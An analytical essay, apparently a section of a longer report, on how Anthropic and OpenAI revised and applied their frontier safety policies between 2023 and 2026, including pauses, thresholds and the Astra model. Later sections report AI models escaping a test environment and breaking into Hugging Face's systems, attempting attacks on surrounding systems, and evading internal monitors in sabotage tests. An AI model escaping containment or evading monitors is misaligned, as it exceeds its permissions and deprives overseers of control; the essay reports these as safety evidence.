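When Anthropic published version 2.0, it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortcomings. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some autonomy tests without amending the policy, though the old wording could be read as requiring an amendment. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

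Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably more dangerous, and it deserves credit for reporting lapses that outsiders would have struggled to find. In three of the four cases, though, it responded partly by changing the policy. It extended the testing interval to six months, clarified the rule on replacing tests and noted in the text that it could not yet predict the safety margin with confidence. Each change has a sensible explanation; for example, staff who have longer to test a model may well test it better. But adding three months to a deadline after missing it by three days also makes compliance easier, and Anthropic could have given the same explanation if that had been its aim.

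The May 2025 change mattered more. The ASL-3 security standard specifies which kinds of attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. Version 2.1 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time.

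Anthropic may have discovered while building its defences that the old wording covered people whom no company could reliably stop. If so, the amendment corrected a mistake. The amendment also came just as the standard was about to apply. If Anthropic could not have met the old wording by the release date, the amendment spared it a choice between delaying its best model and breaking its promise.

TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, published when the model came out, noted that Anthropic had so far kept to its policy, one of the few constraints on any AI company. The statement was fair, since Anthropic was following the version then in force, though it had narrowed the policy the week before.

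Other amendments made the policy stricter. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in who reviews Anthropic's risk reports. A list of amendments is therefore a poor guide to how far a developer has retreated. The May 2025 footnote was a few words long and affected a model days from release, while some longer additions concerned abilities that no model was thought to have.

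### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic described version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite. The company now separates the safeguards it plans to build whatever others do from the more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its progress toward the roadmap's goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which describes what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what it has done about it and how far its safeguards fall short of its recommendations for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with few or no redactions.

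Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the general promise to stop when safeguards are missing. Under its appendix of commitments related to competitors, the company would delay a model mainly if it believed both that it had a clear lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Version 2 required Anthropic to stop unless a rival's conduct excused it, so the default has changed from stopping to continuing.

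Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be much harder to apply than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

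The company also wrote that governments had acted slowly and that politics had turned towards competition and growth. Finally, it expected that no single company could put some of the higher safeguards in place alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had said that security good enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

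Some of these reasons are better excuses for rewriting a promise than others. Anthropic learned from experience that its thresholds were ambiguous, much as Hart and Moore's buyer learns what an item is worth only after signing. Contract theorists would expect a good agreement to leave room for that. But by its own account, Anthropic foresaw in 2023 that it might be unable to build the later safeguards alone, and it also knew that governments might not help. It could have written these risks into the original policy, for example by promising to pause at ASL-4 only if at least one government had by then imposed similar requirements on its rivals. That promise would have given recruits and legislators a more accurate picture of Anthropic's commitment, though it would have impressed them less.

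Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. An open rewrite leaves outsiders better off than a requirement that is strict in name only, because they can see how the commitments have been weakened.

The timing suggests that the pressure was building. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than Anthropic would have liked. If the model had crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that the model's own misaligned goals posed little danger. The next threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, required safeguards beyond ASL-3.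 Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had to report that any model had reached either threshold.

### Who agreed to the change

Nobody outside Anthropic's own governance had to consent to version 3.0, so the rewrite was a unilateral revision and not a renegotiation.

Anthropic gained the most. It could keep training more capable models without safeguards that it doubted it could build, and it no longer risked having to halt while competitors continued. Its investors and customers also gained. The losers were the people the safeguards would have protected and anyone who had joined, praised or imitated the company because it had promised to stop. In exchange, the public received risk reports that disclose more than Anthropic had previously published, but Anthropic alone decided how much to give.

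A counterparty might well have agreed to some change. If a body acting for the public had held a veto and shared Anthropic's view that rivals would carry on through any pause, a lone pause would have been worth little to it, just as the safeguard in the earlier example was worth only 3 to hospitals with good defences of their own. It would have had no reason to insist on the old text, but it could have asked for something in return, and outside review of every risk report, starting with the first, would have been an obvious demand. In February Anthropic wrote that its current models did not yet require external review, although it was running trials.

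The escape clause in version 2.2 was still available, but it did not fit the reasons Anthropic gave. To use it, the company would have had to claim that another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without proper safeguards, and its February announcement made no such claim. Using the clause would also have let outsiders ask every few months whether the rival's conduct still excused weaker safeguards, which the company does not have to justify now that it has deleted the requirement.

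### The dispute over the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the design of the policy, defended version 3.0 in a personal post. He argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, that rigid promises made in ignorance distort risk assessment, and that a pause by one company would do little good.

He is right about the text, since Anthropic had set out a procedure for amendments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding and that other people had relied on it. For example, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published an essay in October 2023 called *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*, which argued that conditional commitments were better than a call to stop immediately because they specify when a developer must pause and what would allow it to resume. That advantage disappears if the developer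 removes the conditions before they apply.

Anthropic's right to revise its policy settles whether it broke a rule, but people can still lose by relying on what they were told. An employer's contract may let it move its office at a month's notice, but if its recruiters have spent two years telling candidates that it will never move, those who bought houses nearby still have a complaint. Karnofsky partly concedes this point in his remark about being bound to the mast.

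How much people relied on the pause commitment is harder to establish. Anthropic's chief executive offers some indirect evidence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, so that those companies will copy it. Some of these recruits presumably had the policy in mind, though he does not single it out. GovAI found that rivals and legislators built on the policy, but they seem to have borrowed its thresholds and safeguards more than its promise to stop. They can keep the thresholds and safeguards now that Anthropic has changed course.

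Karnofsky argues that heavy penalties can distort a company's judgement about its own models. Suppose evaluators are unsure whether a new model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means adding some filters, they can say "probably" and add them. If it means closing the training programme for a year, everyone at the company has a reason to hope that the answer is no, and an ambiguous test makes that answer easier to believe. A heavy penalty can therefore make the company less likely to declare that a threshold has been crossed, which weakens the safeguard the penalty was meant to enforce.

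Anthropic's conduct is consistent with this. It applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and has since written that those safeguards came at a reasonable cost. In early 2026, when crossing a threshold would have had heavier consequences, it was still reporting that its models fell short of the next thresholds, but with less and less confidence. Its models may have fallen short, but an outsider cannot tell honest uncertainty from motivated doubt, which is a reason to take the decision away from the people who would bear the consequences. Removing those consequences also solves the problem, but then crossing the threshold has much less effect.

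Anthropic's position on the value of pausing alone has been fairly consistent. In mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded that a unilateral pause would be easier to arrange than a joint one, but argued that it would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. It wanted several well-resourced developers to agree on what would start and end a pause and who would oversee it. Gan's model, in which rivals slow down only partially, partly supports this position. But a pause can do some good even if nobody copies it. It stops the pausing company's own model from adding to the danger, and if that company is in the lead, it delays the frontier until the next company catches up.

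Zvi Mowshowitz and Habryka also object that abandoning a promise damages credibility even when the promise was unworkable. This objection holds even if Karnofsky is right about everything else. A borrower who cannot repay a loan may be sensible to default, and the lender may even agree, but neither expects the borrower's credit to be as good afterwards. Readers of Anthropic's next promise should allow for the chance that it will be revised too. They should trust it least where keeping it would be most burdensome, because Anthropic kept the manageable part of the old policy and dropped the part that might have stopped its work.

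### Goals instead of requirements

The roadmap gives an early indication of how well nonbinding goals work. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on how changing its data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them.

A harder goal concerned red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic wanted an internal method at least as good at getting around its chemical and biological safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. It set the goal in February 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and was only moderately confident of meeting it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed the goal on 6 October,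 after comparing an automated system with bug bounties it ran between April and September, and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October.

This supports Anthropic's claim that a public target can push a company to do difficult work. But Anthropic chose the target, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed. The goal also required a better tool, which the company had good reason to want. A pause is something the company would rather avoid, so success with research goals is weak evidence that a nonbinding pause commitment would work.

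On the same day, Anthropic added a plan for a policy on the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company thought rules against deploying dangerous models might need to be combined with measures on the pace of research.

### A threshold met in a prospectus

Three weeks later Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds. It did so in a prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public.

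The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can meet it in two ways. It might have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or it might observe or expect AI to improve as much in one year as it previously would have in two. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

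Version 3.0 could have been read as referring to a doubling of researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic had specified in version 3.1 that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities. It called this a clarification, and may well have meant it that way all along. Doubling progress is probably harder than doubling productivity, because progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take, so researchers who get twice as much done will not necessarily improve models twice as fast.

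In a filing on 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

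METR had already been close to the same view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the unredacted version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. With a result that close, the declaration could reasonably have come some months earlier or later.

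Outsiders can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the existence of redactions. This is a reasonable compromise for commercial secrets, but it means the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

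Meeting the threshold triggers a set of plans described in the policy. Anthropic intends to keep records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. It had completed the red-teaming goal a month earlier. Anthropic recommends stronger measures to the whole industry at this point, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

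The February rewrite made a practical difference here. Version 2.1 had called for safeguards beyond ASL-3 at a similar threshold, a dramatic acceleration in the growth of AI capabilities. If that version had still been in force and Anthropic had judged the old threshold met, it would have had to put those safeguards in place or stop training more capable models. Under version 3.4, it instead had plans to carry out and reports to write.

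The episode also fits Karnofsky's argument. In February, when the consequences were heavy, Anthropic was reluctant to say that a model had crossed a research threshold. In November, when they were lighter, it declared that one had been met based on a forecast, before any single model had reached it. The company has replaced a strict rule that it might never have admitted to triggering with a mild one that it applies early. Securities law may also have encouraged candour, since a company that hides something important from investors can be sued.

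### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company was holding back some of its work. Anthropic had restrained itself in several ways, though news coverage tended to describe a single six-week pause.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests |
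| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | While it continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | The first 14 days after training, as an experiment |

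*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's account of the release pause, which had already pushed back some launches. Anthropic had found that its classifiers did not meet the standard it thought more capable models required. The six-week delay applied to pretraining, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei on it at length. He wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models, and needed the time mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment. He added that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic could extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

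These restraints took time and staff. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would have given up half its lead. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from teams that build and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

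Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose by about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors may have thought careful development would protect the company's value. If so, they oppose restraint less reliably than simple models of a board assume. But a single day's price is hard to interpret. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough against encryption had circulated all weekend, and some buyers may have been reacting to them.

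The delays weaken arguments on both sides of the February dispute. They are a counterexample to critics' claim that Anthropic would never slow down without a pledge. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Mowshowitz had concluded from its prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that it would not slow the frontier on its own. A month later it did, at least briefly. But Anthropic had justified removing the pause commitment partly by the difficulty of acting alone, and the delay suggests that it can pause alone for a short time. It could have kept a smaller promise, such as waiting up to two months when its safeguards were not ready.

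The delays cannot show how Anthropic would behave if it wanted to go ahead. A commitment makes a difference only when its maker would prefer to break it. In November, Anthropic's leaders judged that waiting was the better choice, so they would have waited with or without a pledge. Their decision is good evidence that they care about these risks enough to accept some delay, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if a rival were about to overtake them and the safeguards needed another year. In the reputation model's terms, Anthropic has held back when the gain from going ahead was perhaps 10, but nobody has yet seen what it does when the gain is 30.

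Some of the restraint also serves Anthropic's own interests. Anyone who steals a model's weights also steals the product, so Anthropic would want good security even if it cared nothing for the public. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of alignment, because no customer would want a model that tries to escape its test environment. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and had built a system to block such escape attempts. The release pause is somewhat better evidence of concern for others, because much of the harm from misuse falls on people who are not customers.

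It is also hard to know how much Anthropic gave up. Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an insider would probably expose such a cynical manoeuvre. Anthropic has made exposure a little more likely by giving outside evaluators, including METR, employee-like access. But evaluators can check compliance only against a stated standard, and "a higher standard of alignment and security" leaves Anthropic to decide when it has done enough. Under version 1.0, by contrast, the pause would have ended when specified safeguards were in place.

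The 14-day wait is clearer, and critics have attacked it for being so short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous systems, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The difference between that figure and 14 days roughly measures how much less a company will do alone than it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

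Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. He made a similar point in October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), praising the company's bold stands but finding some of its other conduct deeply disappointing. This mixed record gives someone who must decide in advance whether to rely on Anthropic only a rough idea of how it will act. An announced pause also comes too late to influence anyone who had to act before it, such as a legislature deciding whether to regulate.

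In his essay, Amodei makes a new promise. He rejects a general halt to AI development because he believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under version 1.0, Anthropic was to stop if a model reached a certain level of ability before the safeguards were ready, which outsiders could at least try to test. The condition is now a change in what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they would have to report that change themselves, even though doing so would oblige them to close the most valuable part of their business.

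## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic deleted its general pause commitment in February 2026. OpenAI still had a similar commitment that August, when it found that a model called Astra might have reached OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI held back part of its work for several weeks, said it would revise its framework, and released Astra in early September.

### What High and Critical required

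OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. Version 2 defines a High capability as one that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

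| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Critical | No further development until safeguards bring the risk down to High, except work that improves safety | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
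| Tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever its effective scale more than doubles | Before release, and during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the results | Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and they are available |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | Lower priority |

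Under the beta, OpenAI would score each model with and without safeguards. A model that scored Critical without safeguards had to score High or lower with them before OpenAI could develop it further, and Medium or lower before OpenAI could release it.

Version 2 dropped the second score, which came from repeating the capability tests on a model with safeguards in place. OpenAI called this a "flawed approach." The criticism is reasonable, because some safeguards, such as closing a suspicious customer's account, make an attack less likely without changing the model's test results. Under version 2, a committee of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient before the company's leaders decide.

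*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, calls the new structure more sensible but objects that OpenAI does not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI assigned the scores under the beta too, but anyone who saw them could tell whether it was allowed to release the model. Under version 2, the answer depends on what "sufficiently" means, which is open to dispute.

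OpenAI also lowered the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and raised the one for biology. Under the beta, a model was Critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Under version 2, it only has to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". For biology, a model that could help anyone at all to create a known threat was Critical under the beta, but would be only High under version 2.

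The Critical threshold for AI research probably also became harder to reach. The beta gave the example of a model that could independently find and confirm a way to double computing efficiency. Version 2 requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a model that sustains progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months.

### Risks that left the framework

The beta tracked four areas of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Version 2 tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself, into new "research categories". It studies these risks but has set no High or Critical thresholds for them.

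OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a wider response does not excuse OpenAI from responding too. He pointed to the beta's definition of Critical persuasion as an ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI wrote there that such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, which sounds like severe harm. OpenAI may have come to think that no model would soon be that persuasive, but keeping a threshold that no model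 is near takes little effort.

A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers harmful manipulation, a risk related to persuasion, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI could not unilaterally remove manipulation from the regulators' concerns the way it had removed persuasion from its own policy.

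OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance and said it would continue to use the separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, so a regulator who enforces only the *Frontier Governance Framework* might have no power over that promise.

### The exception for other developers' conduct

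Version 2 includes an escape clause for when another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in that area, on these conditions:

- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It will "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
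- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this.

How easily anyone can verify the trigger depends on what the rival has done. If the rival publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough expertise can test its abilities and try to remove its safeguards. If the rival offers the model only through its own service, outsiders can test what the model refuses, but they cannot easily see how the company monitors users or protects the weights. If the rival has developed the model but not released it, even OpenAI may have little evidence. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned only models that a rival releases, which is a narrower trigger than the framework's and easier to observe.

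OpenAI decides whether the rival has met the condition. The framework does not define "rigorously" or require an outside body to agree. The public acknowledgement would at least let others challenge the claim, but probably only after OpenAI had lowered its requirements. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, though the board may also gain from a release.

The requirement to stay above the rival improves on Anthropic's exception, which had no such floor. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards normally stop 95 attacks in 100 and a careless rival's stop 40. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 41. If the rival had the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's cut to justify going below 40, because it would have to stay above 41. The floor therefore prevents two developers from repeatedly using each other's cuts to justify their own. But it still lets every other developer lower its safeguards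 to just above those of the least careful one.

OpenAI may rarely need the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. This ordinary assessment is not subject to the clause's conditions, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because a rival had made the world more dangerous, without announcing an adjustment. In its August and September posts about Astra, OpenAI did not claim that a rival's conduct justified weaker safeguards.

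### Astra reaches the threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its Astra model. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. It added stricter controls, including isolated test environments and better protection for the weights, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its cyber abilities.

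Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued so that staff could test the safeguards. OpenAI had also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to its more capable models.

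Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it covered. This is a substantial burden, but it is less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power because the estimate covers only the monitored work.

The threshold was only part of the reason for the slowdown. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its defences. It might well have paused without a Preparedness Framework, so the pause is weak evidence that the framework restrained it. The extra controls on Astra are better evidence, because OpenAI tied them directly to the Critical threshold.

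OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra OpenAI's first Critical model and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

### Did OpenAI follow the old text?

Under Version 2, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 also requires extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI was adding such safeguards and pausing non-compliant work. By the time it designated Astra as Critical, it considered the safeguards adequate. By that account, OpenAI followed the letter of its policy.

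A stricter reader might argue that OpenAI should have halted all development until it could rule out Critical capability. OpenAI continued some of Astra's training throughout, and restarted its largest run before formally designating the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required OpenAI to slow development until safeguards were ready, but the framework's word is "halt". OpenAI could reply that the halt applies only after a model has reached the threshold, and ends once the company has specified the safeguards needed.

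That reply shows how little the halt requires. Version 2 lists security controls and examples of safeguards for High models but sets no standard for Critical ones, so OpenAI had to write one after Astra arrived. The framework let OpenAI decide what would end the halt, so OpenAI could resume work as soon as it wrote a standard, without breaking its promise, using an escape clause or amending the text.

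OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Such an update would have let it set the standard before anyone knew which safeguards would be ready for Astra. OpenAI had about sixteen months to make the update but apparently did not, since its posts in August and September 2026 still used version 2's definition. Although an expectation is weaker than a promise, outsiders could check whether OpenAI met this one.

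In a very similar example scenario in the beta, staff forecast that a model will become Critical for cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards are in place, and a qualified outside auditor, if one is available, confirms that they work before development continues. With Astra, OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged that the safeguards met it. It also promised to have government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model's abilities, but such tests do not amount to approval of its safeguards.

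The evidence for Astra's safeguards was considerable. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one request in twelve still got past Astra itself, although OpenAI had further layers of protection around it. Another test gave models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

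OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. In some sabotage tasks, researchers told Astra to evade the internal monitors, and it sometimes did. OpenAI later added that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but version 2 sets no level of reliability that the safeguards had to reach, so even with all these figures, readers cannot tell whether Astra passed.

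### The preparedness team

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, just before the Astra announcements. According to the report, the company gave responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, and described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

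OpenAI denied this, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

Both sides seem to agree that different people lead the work on different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Whether they are called a team matters less than whether someone without responsibility for launching products still combines the evidence and can take an unwelcome conclusion to OpenAI's leadership. A shared head of safety could do this, but OpenAI's statement does not establish how much time or independence she has for it.

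The beta version of the framework required the preparedness team to keep a scorecard of risks, forecast new ones and send monthly reports to the company's leaders and board. Version 2's decision procedure gives the team no such duties and relies on the Safety Advisory Group. If OpenAI did disband the team, it would have broken the procedure in the beta but probably not the one in force.

### New practices, but no new framework

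OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The incident supports OpenAI's case for revising the framework, because rules that focus on release can miss dangers that arise during training.

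OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), reports that OpenAI also proposed giving each of several senior managers the power to veto a run. It adds that OpenAI had just announced another pause in training its latest models, after more reports of unexpected behaviour by AI agents.

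*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes a further check in the guidelines. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. OpenAI was already putting these measures into practice. They are stricter than version 2, under which the Safety Advisory Group can advise the company's leaders but not block them. However, the managers with a veto still work for OpenAI, and nothing in the guidelines as reported stops the company from changing them.

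By late October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* had described offline training environments and how the company was resuming frontier training with stronger defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave a fuller account in November. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

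None of these documents is a new Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices. The *Safety* newsroom listed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and OpenAI appears not to have published one by early December. Version 2 therefore seems to remain in force, more than three months after OpenAI announced plans to change it.

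### Updated from experience, or reopened under pressure?

On a favourable reading, OpenAI kept its pledge and then set out to improve it. It designated its model as Critical, although it could have exploited the ambiguity in its tests to call the model High. It delayed training, accepted the expense of monitoring and restricted some of Astra's abilities. It announced the revision openly, and had written in version 2 that it expected to make one. Several of its new practices go further than the old text. Unlike Anthropic, which removed its promise to halt in February, OpenAI still had its promise in place when it became relevant.

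A more sceptical reading is that OpenAI moved to revise its rules as soon as they began to constrain it. It announced the revision eleven days after its first warning about Astra, while its largest training run was on hold. It did not write the Critical standard until it had a Critical model to release, and then it decided for itself what was good enough. The delay lasted less than a month, so, like Anthropic's in November, it is weak evidence of what the company would do if waiting became much more expensive.

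The sceptical reading is a stronger criticism of the framework than of OpenAI's conduct. The company did slow down, and nothing it has published since August weakens the old requirements. But the framework deserves only limited credit for that, because OpenAI could have set an easier standard, released Astra sooner and still claimed to comply.

OpenAI's internal records could help settle the question. If the Safety Advisory Group wrote down a Critical standard before it saw how Astra's safeguards performed, that would strongly support the favourable reading. If staff lowered a draft standard after Astra failed to meet it, the sceptics would be right. A list of the Astra work that continued between 7 and 28 August would show how close OpenAI came to a halt. It would also help to know whether the group recommended release without reservations, and whether the company's leaders ever overruled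 it.

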